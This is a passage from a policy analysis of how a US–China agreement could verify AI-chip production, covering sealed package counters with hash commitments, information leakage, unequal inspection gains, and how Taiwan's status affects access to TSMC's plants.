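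A package counter could be simpler than a radiation detector. A light beam and a chain of basic switches can count to a million. Recognising a chip from an X-ray or reading its serial number takes a modern image sensor and much more computing power. A sensible system would use the simple device for counting and have inspectors check the identity of a few packages by hand.

If the device needed a modern processor, each side could supply one, and the display would show a match only if both processors reported one. This would prevent either side from faking a match alone, but either could still cause a false mismatch or leak data, so the display should be the processors' only connection to the outside.

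### A design for a packaging line

A device of this kind could check a packaging plant's declarations without showing inspectors the daily numbers. It would use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any message into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash, but no one knows a practical way to recover the message from its hash or to find two messages with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to a number by handing over its hash, and reveal the number later.

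The plant needs to hash its daily package count together with a long random number. Otherwise, if it ships fewer than 100,000 packages a day, the inspecting side could hash every possible count in a moment and see which one matches. The random number makes this impossible in practice.

The procedure could work as follows:

1. Before each day's packages leave the final test, the operator writes down their number, N, and a new random number, r. The operator gives inspectors only the hash, h = H(N, r), and inspectors enter it into the device.
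2. The packages pass through a single exit, where a sensor counts them.
3. The operator enters N and r. The device calculates the hash again and checks it against h, so the operator cannot change N after the count.
4. The device adds N to a monthly declared total and its own count to a monthly measured total, then erases the daily figures.
5. At the end of the month, it shows "match" if every hash was valid and the two totals agree within a set margin. Otherwise it shows "mismatch".

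Suppose 10,000 packages pass the device each day and the operator declares 9,900. After 30 days the declared total is 3,000 too low, and the device shows a mismatch. If the operator instead sends the 100 undeclared packages out by another door each day, the totals agree, so the device would work only alongside cameras and checks of the other exits.

A match shows that the declarations were accurate but does not reveal how many chips the plant made, which both sides need to know. The operator would therefore announce the annual total at the end of the year, and the device would confirm that it equalled the sum of the declarations. In a dispute, the operator could reveal N and r for a particular day. Inspectors could check them against the hash they had received months earlier and compare N with the memory supplier's records.

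The margin allowed for counting errors would have to balance false alarms against hidden packages. With no margin, a sensor that miscounted one package in a million would cause false alarms in about 26% of months at a plant shipping 300,000 packages a month. A margin of ten packages a month would prevent nearly all of these, but would let the operator hide about 120 packages a year. The agreement would also need a procedure for mismatches, starting with error codes for the host and a recount of the stock, so that a faulty sensor did not cause a diplomatic incident.

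Recent studies of AI verification suggest that similar devices could work in data centres. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, using specialised monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues also think such monitoring is achievable, but warn that many of the technologies have "yet to be built or stress-tested" and that, until they are, states could probably get round the technical measures. Counting packages is much easier than checking what thousands of chips are computing, so a counter could be ready sooner. But the warhead equipment was tested in laboratories and at nuclear sites, which is weak evidence of how well a device would survive years beside a packaging line. A trial in a working plant would have to measure the counter's error rate and how much it slowed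 production.

### What the reports could still reveal

A device that shows only a match or a mismatch can still leak information if its rules are badly designed. If inspectors could choose the number it compared with its count, and it showed whether the count was higher or lower, they could find any count below a million in about 20 guesses. Only the operator should therefore be able to enter declarations. A device that reported after every 10,000 packages would reveal the plant's output through the frequency of its reports, so reports should come on fixed dates. The operator should also submit a hash on days when nothing ships, because a missing hash would reveal a shutdown.

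How much a report reveals also depends on what the other side already knows. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring how much an inspector learns from a test, given what the inspector knew before. By this standard, a competitor could learn more from an annual total than an official would. A competitor that already knew roughly how many chips Nvidia had ordered could subtract them from the total to estimate everyone else's orders.

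Monthly totals could reveal when a new product entered production or when a customer cut its orders, while annual totals would hide most of this. A plant that published both how many dies it received and how many chips it shipped would also reveal its packaging yield.

The same method could check a fab's yield without revealing it. In the hypothetical fab from the section on declarations, sealed counters would record 300,000 good dies and 300,000 rejects a month. The device would compare both numbers with the operator's committed figures and report only whether they matched. This would expose a falsely declared yield of 45%, if inspectors also confirmed that the rejects were genuine. But to keep its yield secret, the fab could not publish both its wafer total and its good-die total, because anyone could calculate the average yield from them.

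Two harmless-looking totals can also reveal customers' orders. Suppose a plant packages B300s and another company's chip that counts as half a B300. It reports one million packages a year and 900,000 B300-equivalents. If x is the number of B300s and y the number of the other chip, then

x + y = 1,000,000

x + 0.5y = 900,000

The only solution is 800,000 B300s and 200,000 of the other chip. If the agreement limits computing power, the plant should publish only the total in B300-equivalents and let the device check the number of packages internally.

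## Why equal inspection rights give unequal information

Even if every counter worked and both governments inspected under identical rules, they would not learn the same amount, because they start with different knowledge and US-aligned output is many times China's. In 1951 the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* assessed a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's forces and weapons. It concluded that Moscow already knew far more about the United States than Washington knew about the Soviet Union. A well-designed census would therefore probably give Washington the more valuable information at first. Today Washington again knows less about its rival's output than Beijing knows about US-aligned output, at least from public sources.

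### Four meanings of "equal"

Negotiators could mean at least four things by equal monitoring:

- Equal rights of access: each side may visit the same number of plants, equally often, with the same notice and instruments.
- Equal intrusion: each side gives up about as much as the other in secrets, security and lost production.
- Equal information gained: monitoring narrows each government's estimate of the other's output by the same factor.
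- Equal residual uncertainty: both governments end with equally wide ranges, measured either in per cent or in chips.

Equal inspection rights are the easiest to write into a treaty because anyone can count visits. The INF Treaty took this approach by giving each country one missile plant to monitor. But the same number of visits reveals much less about a larger industry. In the earlier sampling example, China needed 269 random checks to have the same chance of detecting cheating as the United States had with six.

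Intrusion has no natural unit, so nobody can say how many glimpses of TSMC's production line are as intrusive as one list of SMIC's suppliers. Information and residual uncertainty are easier to calculate, and the 2026 forecasts show how much the two differ.

### A worked example

Feith cited forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output ranging from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 111,000 ± 44%. This example assumes that Beijing knows US-aligned output, which he put at 6.89 million, to within ±5%, and that monitoring narrows each government's uncertainty about the other's output to ±2%. It also lets Huawei stand for all of China and treats every value within a range as equally likely, although Huawei's range consists of two conflicting forecasts.

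Information theory measures this kind of narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the range:

information gained = log₂(range before ÷ range after)

Washington's range becomes 22 times narrower, a gain of log₂(44 ÷ 2), or about 4.5 bits of information, while Beijing's becomes only 2.5 times narrower, a gain of log₂(5 ÷ 2), or about 1.3 bits.

Measured in chips, however, Beijing's margin of error falls more than Washington's. It falls by 207,000 B300-equivalents, from 345,000 to 138,000, while Washington's falls by about 47,000, from 49,000 to about 2,200. Even after monitoring, Beijing's margin is larger than the midpoint of the forecasts for Huawei's entire output.

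The table shows what each kind of equality would require.

| Rule | Margin for Huawei | Margin for US-aligned output | Washington gains | Beijing gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage | ±2,200 (2%) | ±138,000 (2%) | 4.5 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Same information, strict | ±2,200 (2%) | ±15,600 (0.23%) | 4.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Same information, loose | ±19,600 (18%) | ±138,000 (2%) | 1.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
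| Same number of chips | ±2,200 (2%) | ±2,200 (0.03%) | 4.5 bits | 7.3 bits |

Inspectors probably could not achieve a margin of 0.03%, which is a tenth of the 0.3% uncertainty that the IAEA allows at a uranium fuel plant. The two governments could instead accept a margin of 138,000 on both sides. The United States would then not need to inspect anything in China, because its existing margin of 49,000 is already smaller. A Chinese negotiator could therefore argue that equality entitles Beijing to inspect TSMC without opening SMIC to American inspectors.

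Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a general tension that the strategist Thomas Schelling identified between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best deal. Here, each side could hold out for the definition of equality that suits it and still claim to want equality.

The ±5% is probably too generous to Beijing. Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production* gives a range of 21,489 to 36,535 for Nvidia's A800 chips in the last quarter of 2022, and 84,982 to 160,359 for Google's TPU v4 in the next quarter. These ranges are roughly ±25–35% around the central estimates. Errors for different products partly cancel in an annual total, but an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong assumption about prices, does not. The two estimates of Nvidia's 2025 volume given earlier, 3.7 million and 4.5 million chips, are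 about 10% below and above their midpoint.

| What Beijing knows before monitoring | Margin in B300-equivalents | Information gained by reaching ±2% |
|---|---|---|
| ±2% | 138,000 | 0 bits |
| ±5% | 345,000 | 1.3 bits |
| ±10% | 689,000 | 2.3 bits |
| ±20% | 1.4 million | 3.3 bits |
| ±44% | 3 million | 4.5 bits |

How much Washington already knows is also uncertain. Extending Huawei's range to include Epoch AI's estimate, about 230,000 B300-equivalents, would raise Washington's gain to 4.8 bits. If American spies had already narrowed the range to ±20%, the gain would be 3.3 bits, the same as Beijing's if Beijing also started at ±20%. Washington therefore gains more bits under most, but not all, plausible assumptions, though Beijing has the larger margin in chips in every case.

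That imbalance is unlikely to disappear soon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company relies on Chinese HBM.

### Which uncertainty matters

Under a fixed cap, the important number is how many chips a country could make above its limit without the other being sure it had done so. If each cap equalled the central estimate in the example, US-aligned companies could exceed theirs by about 138,000 B300-equivalents, and Huawei its own by 2,200.

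Whether this is dangerous depends on what each government fears. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 138,000 B300s would reach that total in under an hour, and 2,200 would take a little over two days. Either margin is therefore large enough to worry a government that fears one secret training run. The margins would matter much less to a government concerned about the overall balance, because each is only 2% of that side's annual output.

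If the agreement limited the ratio between the two sides' output, percentage errors in the output estimates would matter more than errors in the number of chips. The central estimates give a ratio of 62 to 1. Assuming each government knows its own side's output, Washington could initially narrow the ratio only to between 43 and 111, while Beijing could narrow it to between 59 and 65. If each could estimate the other side's output to within 2%, both could narrow the ratio to between about 61 and 63. Requiring equal percentage accuracy would be fair under such a limit, although Washington would gain nearly all the improvement.

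The choice of unit could matter far more than a 2% counting error. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would, depending on whether Blackwell chips were counted at their 4-bit or 8-bit speed. That estimate assumes no exports to China and no smuggling.

A third purpose is to warn of a breakout, in which a country expands production before the other can respond. A 2% margin on annual output is about a week's production for either side, but in the example, US-aligned companies would match Huawei's output for the year in six days. If their reports arrived a month late, Beijing would not know about 574,000 B300-equivalents, or five years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. Beijing therefore needs frequent reports more than a very exact annual total.

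Washington would need to know what China could make next year as well as what it made last year. Patel and colleagues calculated that making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the capacity they expected SMIC to have in 2026. SMIC could switch wafers from phone chips to AI chips without building anything. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of increasing China's advanced capacity fivefold within two years. If Huawei's output also rose fivefold, it would reach 555,000 B300-equivalents, or 8% of US-aligned output in 2026. An exact count of finished chips would give little warning of such an increase unless inspectors also saw capacity and stored parts.

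### The trade-off between transparency and security

Unequal information would be easier to accept if neither government could use it to harm the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also make it easier to attack the country under inspection. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Where monitoring reveals only cheating, the first state has no reason to cheat if

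δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- τ is the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm.
- λ is the probability that the attempt succeeds within one period.
- S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict.
- G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ, a number below one, gives future gains and losses less weight.

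The left side is the most a cheat could expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With no discounting and invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 33% of attempts to cheat. Doubling G to 100 raises the required detection rate to 89%.

A state can safely allow only limited monitoring, because if inspections gave the other side too large an advantage, that side would prefer attacking to keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect. They find that no agreement is possible if either state faces a severe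 enough trade-off between showing its compliance and protecting its security.

Iraq is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, especially at his palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

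The historical cases show that officials worried about the trade-off, but proving that it was the main reason negotiations failed is harder. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have also used arms control to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by agreement. Their reply does not explain why the weaker side would accept. Beijing could reject limits that fixed a ratio of 62 to 1 even if inspections revealed no secrets.

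For AI chips, the trade-off is probably severe inside fabs and milder at their exits. Coe and Vaynman expect small items that resemble civilian goods to need more intrusive inspections, and AI chips are small and often share production lines with phone chips. AI chips also have valuable civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition without limiting such uses. But fabs are large, few and slow to build, so they are easier to monitor than mobile missiles.

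Inspectors could also expose different secrets on each side. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states, particularly where the plants are government facilities. That description fits China better than Taiwan or South Korea, where listed companies run the plants and already publish much about them. But TSMC's process knowledge is probably worth more to a competitor than SMIC's.

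### Being overestimated or underestimated

Inspections can also hurt a country just by correcting an overestimate of its strength. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

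China could also benefit if American officials overestimate how many chips Huawei makes, because they may then conclude that export controls have failed and are not worth the lost sales. A reliable count showing low output would help those who want to keep the controls. Feith and the Council on Foreign Relations already use low estimates of Chinese output to argue for the controls.

An underestimate also has advantages for Beijing. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, because revealing it would lead an opponent to take countermeasures. For Huawei, those countermeasures would probably be tighter export controls. An accurate count could therefore hurt Beijing whether current estimates are too high or too low.

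China might refuse access to a fab because it has a hidden production line or an illegal supplier, or because it fears sabotage, so a refusal would not prove that it wants ambiguity. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for, and plenty against, the common belief that Iraq resisted inspections to keep Iran guessing about Iraq's weapons.

Inspections would reveal less about the total output of US-aligned companies than about that of Chinese companies, because Nvidia wants investors to know how much it sells. If Beijing underestimated US-aligned output, it might feel less urgency to subsidise Chinese fabs. If it overestimated, it might spend more, or decide that catching up was hopeless. American officials could not be sure which mistake would help them.

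Accurate monitoring could also help the country under inspection by making its honest declarations believable. Coe and Vaynman assume that it cannot help, because a state would already have revealed any information that helped it, but this overlooks whether others would believe what the state revealed. *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, a US Special National Intelligence Estimate that the State Department later published, assessed Khrushchev's January 1960 claim that the Soviet forces had 3,623,000 personnel. American analysts already had enough evidence to judge it "substantially correct". Beijing could similarly check a US declaration against company accounts. Washington has no comparable accounts for Huawei, so inspections may be the only way for China to prove an honest declaration.

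### The case that China would lose more

On this view, Washington would learn more than Beijing and have more ways to use what it learned. Feith wants the Commerce Department to consider adding dozens of fabs that reportedly work for Huawei to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. Inspectors could find evidence to confirm those reports. Beijing has no similar power to stop ASML from supplying TSMC.

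Equal access would also expose more of China's own territory than of America's, because most of the plants that serve American designers are outside the United States. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, judged that the Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly on military grounds, because access might help the United States choose targets. Chinese generals could object to visits to SMIC for the same reason.

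Parts of this case have good replies. Satellites can already find large fabs, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. China can also retaliate against American controls. Feith says that after Beijing threatened retaliation, the Commerce Department shelved a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

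A count alone would probably not change Washington's view of China much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's computing output in 2026 is only 6% of Nvidia's. Measured in number of chips, Beijing would also remove more uncertainty than Washington would. These arguments are convincing if inspectors only count what leaves a plant, but much weaker if they also record tools and suppliers, which Washington could then target.

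### The case that the United States and its partners would lose more

The leader in a technology has more to lose when competitors see how it works. The CIA recognised this in 1951 and wanted to exclude manufacturing processes, which it called "the measure of US technological superiority". It warned that after the early phases of a census, the Soviet Union might gain more valuable information than the United States. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States occasionally proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe at home, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

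Washington might also get a much less complete count than Beijing. TSMC's fabs are publicly known, but some of Huawei's suppliers may be hidden. Suppose monitoring shows that declared Chinese plants make 111,000 B300-equivalents, ± 2%, but Washington can't rule out another 50,000 from undeclared ones. Total output could then be anywhere from about 109,000 to 163,000. Washington's information gain would fall from 4.5 bits to about 0.8, less than Beijing's 1.3, even though the United States and its partners would have opened the world's most advanced chip plants to monitoring.

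The CIA's answer to the first problem was to limit inspectors mostly to numbers, types and sizes, and to carry out each step in both countries at the same time. It accepted that this would reduce what the United States learned. The same rule would suit chip plants, because a count of US-aligned output would reveal fairly little beyond what companies already publish, and inspectors would not see TSMC's process.

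The risk of hidden fabs is harder to answer. Refusing monitoring would not remove it, and would leave Washington uncertain about the declared plants as well. But American negotiators should judge a ±2% count of declared plants by how much it would reduce their uncertainty about China's total output. If they suspect large undeclared fabs, the reduction may be too small to justify giving Beijing equal access.

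## Taiwan's status and access to TSMC

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could open plants in Arizona and Shanghai to inspectors, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan, because neither government runs the island. Beijing claims it, and Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so an agreement without these plants would leave most US-aligned output uncounted. Negotiators would need a way to count chips there without making any of the three governments give up its position on Taiwan's status.

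### Three positions on Taiwan's status

Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic of China (PRC) is China's only legal government. It relies heavily on UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the PRC in October 1971.

Taiwan's government, officially the Republic of China, rejects this. According to the Taipei Times (2025), its foreign ministry says the resolution only expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, does not mention Taiwan, and gives Beijing no right to represent it at the UN. Taipei also says the PRC has never ruled the island. *MAC reaffirms People's Republic of China has never ruled Taiwan* (2025) reports that Wang, a scholar at Renmin University of China, replied that the PRC does exercise sovereign powers over Taiwan, partly because international bodies often consult Beijing about Taiwan's participation. If an inspectorate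 asked Beijing's permission to visit TSMC, he could cite that as another example.

The United States recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and maintains unofficial relations with Taipei under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, quotes a State Department official as saying in May 2024 that Resolution 2758 did not commit the UN to a position on Taiwan's ultimate political status. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, the "Six Assurances" that Washington has given Taipei include promises not to mediate between Taiwan and China or become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty.

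Each government could therefore read a claim about sovereignty into an ordinary inspection:

- If Chinese officials entered a TSMC fab under a US–China treaty, Beijing could describe the visit as a domestic inspection. Taipei would see a government that threatens it with force acting as if it already ruled the island.
- If Taiwan signed the agreement as a state, Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join.
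- If Washington consented on Taiwan's behalf, Taipei could say that the United States had bargained away its most valuable industry. Washington also has no legal power to open a Taiwanese factory.

Taiwan's status complicates even routine treaty language. A rule making each government responsible for plants on its own territory would work for SMIC and for Samsung's plants in China, but Beijing could read it as making China the host of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the agreement would have to deal with Taiwan separately. Beijing also could not accept Taiwan giving Chinese inspectors diplomatic immunity, because that would treat them as officials of a foreign state, but it would resist leaving them subject to Taiwanese courts.

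### Nuclear inspections in Taiwan

The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for more than fifty years despite this dispute. The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear material and equipment under a 1955 agreement and at first checked their use itself. It handed this job to the IAEA under a three-way agreement in 1964. A new agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/158) replaced it on 6 December 1971.

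The date matters because the UN had given China's seat to Beijing six weeks earlier. Three days after the signing, the IAEA's board recognised the PRC as the only government entitled to represent China in the agency. The IAEA, the United States and the Republic of China had therefore signed just in time. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out how the arrangement works:

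1. Taipei promises not to use any listed material, equipment or facility for military purposes. The United States makes the same promise about certain material that it receives from Taiwan.
2. The two governments jointly tell the IAEA about transfers between them. The agency keeps the list and sends both of them a copy at least once a year.
3. The IAEA inspects what is on the list, and the United States suspends its own right to do so.
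4. If the IAEA can no longer do its job, the items come off the list. The agency may then give the United States the information it needs to exercise its own rights again.

Any party can end the agreement with six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium produced in Taiwan until the agency releases it.

Beijing initially wanted IAEA inspections in Taiwan to stop. Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, reported that IAEA officials believed their agreements still bound them and that the United States was pressing them to continue. They were willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. Inspectors went to Taiwan in October 1972. A second telegram, from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972), reports that China's ambassador would allow contact with the IAEA only if it cut all ties with Taipei,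 including inspections. Officials worried that a Canadian reactor under construction in Taiwan could produce 10–15 kg of plutonium a year. They also doubted that ending the inspections would persuade China to join the agency.

The arrangement also continued after the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, because Section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing agreements with Taiwan in force.

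China's entry into the IAEA in 1983 was a harder test of the agency's safeguards relationship with Taiwan. The Chinese delegate, Wang Shu, called the measures taken by the Taiwan authorities "absolutely illegal and null and void" and asked the agency to make the relationship non-governmental (IAEA, *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1984).

In private, Chinese officials had been more flexible. The CIA's *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983), written five days before that speech, reports that they accepted that inspections in Taiwan were in China's own interest and did not oppose the arrangement as long as it was consistent with their position that Taiwan was not a separate state. IAEA officials promised to describe Taiwan's participation as "non-governmental" and to call the island "Taiwan, China". This is an American account of private talks, but the IAEA's later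 practice supports part of it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. According to the next footnote, the names in the report imply no opinion on any territory's legal status.

IAEA staff carry out the inspections, some unannounced. According to Taiwan's nuclear regulator in *國際原子能總署* (2024), Taipei pays for the visits and must approve each inspector in advance. It can therefore keep PRC nationals out, even though China is a member of the agency.

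Taiwan has also accepted new obligations since losing recognition. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025) says that in 1998 Taiwan agreed, through an exchange of letters, to wider inspections under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. A new nuclear agreement with the United States, made in 2014, bans uranium enrichment and reprocessing in Taiwan. The parties were the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, the unofficial bodies the two governments use instead of embassies. The White House's *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014) refers throughout to "the authorities on Taiwan" rather than to a government.

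### How well the precedent fits chips

The notes to the MIRI draft suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip plants. The nuclear case shows that Beijing can tolerate inspections in Taiwan when it wants the result and the wording protects its claim to Taiwan. It has a similar reason to tolerate chip inspections, because without them it could not verify most US-aligned chip output. Using an international inspectorate also avoids the problem of immunity. Under INFCIRC/158, Taipei grants inspectors privileges as IAEA staff, whatever their nationality.

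Beijing inherited INFCIRC/158, but it would negotiate a chip agreement from the start. That 1971 text gives Taipei equal standing with Washington, including the right to name an arbitrator in disputes, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree to that today. An exchange of letters with a technical body, as in 1998, is a more realistic model.

A second difference is that Beijing would itself use the inspection results. In the nuclear case, it only needs the IAEA to confirm that Taiwan is not making weapons. In a chip agreement, it would need a production figure accurate enough to compare with a limit, and it would want a way to check the inspectors' work. The fallback in INFCIRC/158 would not help, because it returns inspection rights to the United States. If a technical body stopped inspecting TSMC, Beijing would have to rely on US reports.

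Taiwan ended its secret work on nuclear weapons under American pressure after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, defected in 1988. Inspections alone had not ended the work. Washington had great influence because Taiwan depended on it for nuclear fuel and protection. It has similar influence over TSMC through American customers and tools, but Beijing might doubt that Washington would use it against a company that makes chips for Nvidia.

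Finally, US–China relations are much worse than in 1983. The CIA warned then that a deterioration could cause trouble for the arrangement, and said that Chinese officials regarded it as only an "interim solution". It has lasted so far, but Beijing still raises the subject with the IAEA. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in May 2023 that the IAEA's head had told China's foreign minister that the agency took China's concerns about Taiwan seriously.

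### Chemical weapons and world trade

Kassenova (2012), in *Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma*, describes Taiwan as an outsider that cannot formally join many arrangements against the spread of weapons. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which only states can join. It opened for signature in 1993, long after Taiwan had lost its UN seat, so Taiwan had no earlier agreement to continue. The convention's inspectors therefore have no right to visit Taiwan's large chemical industry. The convention also bans members from trading the more dangerous chemicals it covers with non-members and requires guarantees about how some others will be used.

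If a compute agreement copied this model, its members could not buy AI chips from Taiwan, which would cut them off from most of the world's supply. Everyone therefore has a strong reason to include Taiwan in some form. Leaving it out would also make smuggling easier. The Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* points out that Taiwan lies on major shipping routes, and cites several cases in which goods useful for weapons reached third parties from or through the island.

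The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a full member in January 2002, a few weeks after China joined. Its rules allow a "separate customs territory" to join if it has full autonomy over its foreign trade, and Taiwan joined as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Wikipedia's *Taiwan and international organizations* lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei" in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and "Taipei,China" in the Asian Development Bank.

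The WTO admits customs territories as well as states, and a compute agreement could similarly admit any territory that controls its own chip exports. But the WTO does not send inspectors into factories, and Beijing would probably be less flexible about an agreement on national security. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed Executive Council to add states with "specific leverage over AI development". Few governments have more of this leverage than Taiwan's, but Beijing would be on the council from the start and would probably oppose Taiwan's admission.

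Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. According to the Stimson Center, Taiwan and the United States instead issued a separate joint statement on the declaration in January 2026. This looser form of association worked because China was not involved.

### Taiwan's law on core technologies

Taipei's consent would also have to comply with Taiwanese law. Taiwan's National Security Act, amended in 2022, makes it a crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of a foreign country, mainland China or hostile foreign forces. Offenders face up to 12 years in prison. The official list of these technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and finer and some kinds of advanced packaging, so it covers the processes used to make nearly every leading AI chip and the 2-nanometre process at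 issue in the leak case.

A monthly count of packages probably would not reveal protected technology, but yields, mask records and machine settings could. TSMC's staff would need legal certainty before they showed inspectors anything, so Taiwan's legislature might have to pass a law defining what they could disclose. The law would be controversial. In 2014 students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with Beijing that did not cover chip factories.

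PRC nationals already need a permit to enter Taiwan, and the authorities can refuse one on security grounds. Taipei would object to Chinese inspectors because of the risks of sabotage and of spies among TSMC's staff, as well as the risk to trade secrets. It would also object to Chinese-made instruments, since a counter with a hidden transmitter could stay in a plant for years after the inspector left.

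Beijing could check the counters without sending anyone to Taiwan, because they could be randomly selected and later dismantled at a neutral laboratory. But it would also need evidence that nobody had bypassed them while they were in use.

### Six routes to a count

| Route | Who must consent | What it would miss | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in Arizona only | Washington and TSMC | Most logic dies and nearly all current packaging | Beijing |
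| Monitoring after chips leave Taiwan | Governments of countries that receive the chips | Chips and dies that stay in Taiwan or go elsewhere | Beijing; server makers |
| Contract with TSMC | TSMC and its customers; in practice, Taipei | Other companies' plants, unless they sign too | Customers; Beijing |
| Unilateral declaration by Taipei | Taipei and TSMC | Independent checks, unless Taipei invites them | Beijing |
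| Trilateral arrangement with a technical body | Taipei, Washington and the body, with Beijing's acquiescence | Undeclared stocks and plants | Beijing or Taipei, depending on the wording |
| Neutral inspectors | Taipei, Beijing and TSMC | Anything the two sides would trust only their own experts to judge | Intelligence agencies in Washington and Beijing |

Monitoring only TSMC's Arizona fabs would avoid the question of Taiwan's status, but would cover little of the output. In May the Stimson Center reported that only one of the six fabs TSMC plans there was operating. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of advanced logic chips. Even if Arizona made all the rest, and AI chips were split the same way, 8.1 million of nine million B300-equivalents would go unmonitored. That is 35 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

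The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to a Reuters report that the Stimson Center cites. Until packaging plants open in Arizona, inspectors there would see dies rather than finished chips. Arizona would be a good place to test counters, but Taipei might object even there because the fabs use processes that TSMC developed in Taiwan.

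Inspectors could count packaged chips after they leave Taiwan, as they arrive at server factories in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere. Taiwan would not have to admit any inspectors, but it could help by publishing its export records. The main gap is chips that never reach a monitored factory. If 5% of output stayed in Taiwan or went to an unmonitored country, the count would miss 450,000 B300-equivalents a year.

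Memory shipment records would help estimate that gap. Nine million chips built like the B300 need 72 million HBM stacks, most of them from South Korea's two makers. Beijing could use those companies' records of shipments to Taiwan to roughly check TSMC's packaging without visiting the island. The records would not cover Micron's share or show which stacks had been used and which were in storage.

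TSMC could agree to monitoring by contract. It could hire an auditor and publish the result, or its American customers could require an audit as a condition of their orders. Washington has already used TSMC's dependence on American technology to obtain data. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a US rule of January 2025 that required chipmakers to collect information about their customers and report it periodically to the Commerce Department. The rule covered exports, not total production. The paper, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, also expresses doubt that the department could enforce the rule and a related one.

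An audit under a contract with TSMC would avoid the question of diplomatic recognition, but Beijing would have little reason to trust it if TSMC or Nvidia chose the auditor. If TSMC broke the contract, a court might award damages without restoring the auditor's access.

Taiwan could declare its annual output of AI chips and promise to follow the agreement's rules. It has made such commitments before, ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and in 2014 the White House still regarded it as bound by both. Beijing could formally object to the declaration's wording and still use the figures. It could compare them with TSMC's published revenue, but that comparison could easily miss a large hidden stock of chips. Taipei could also withdraw its promise at any time.

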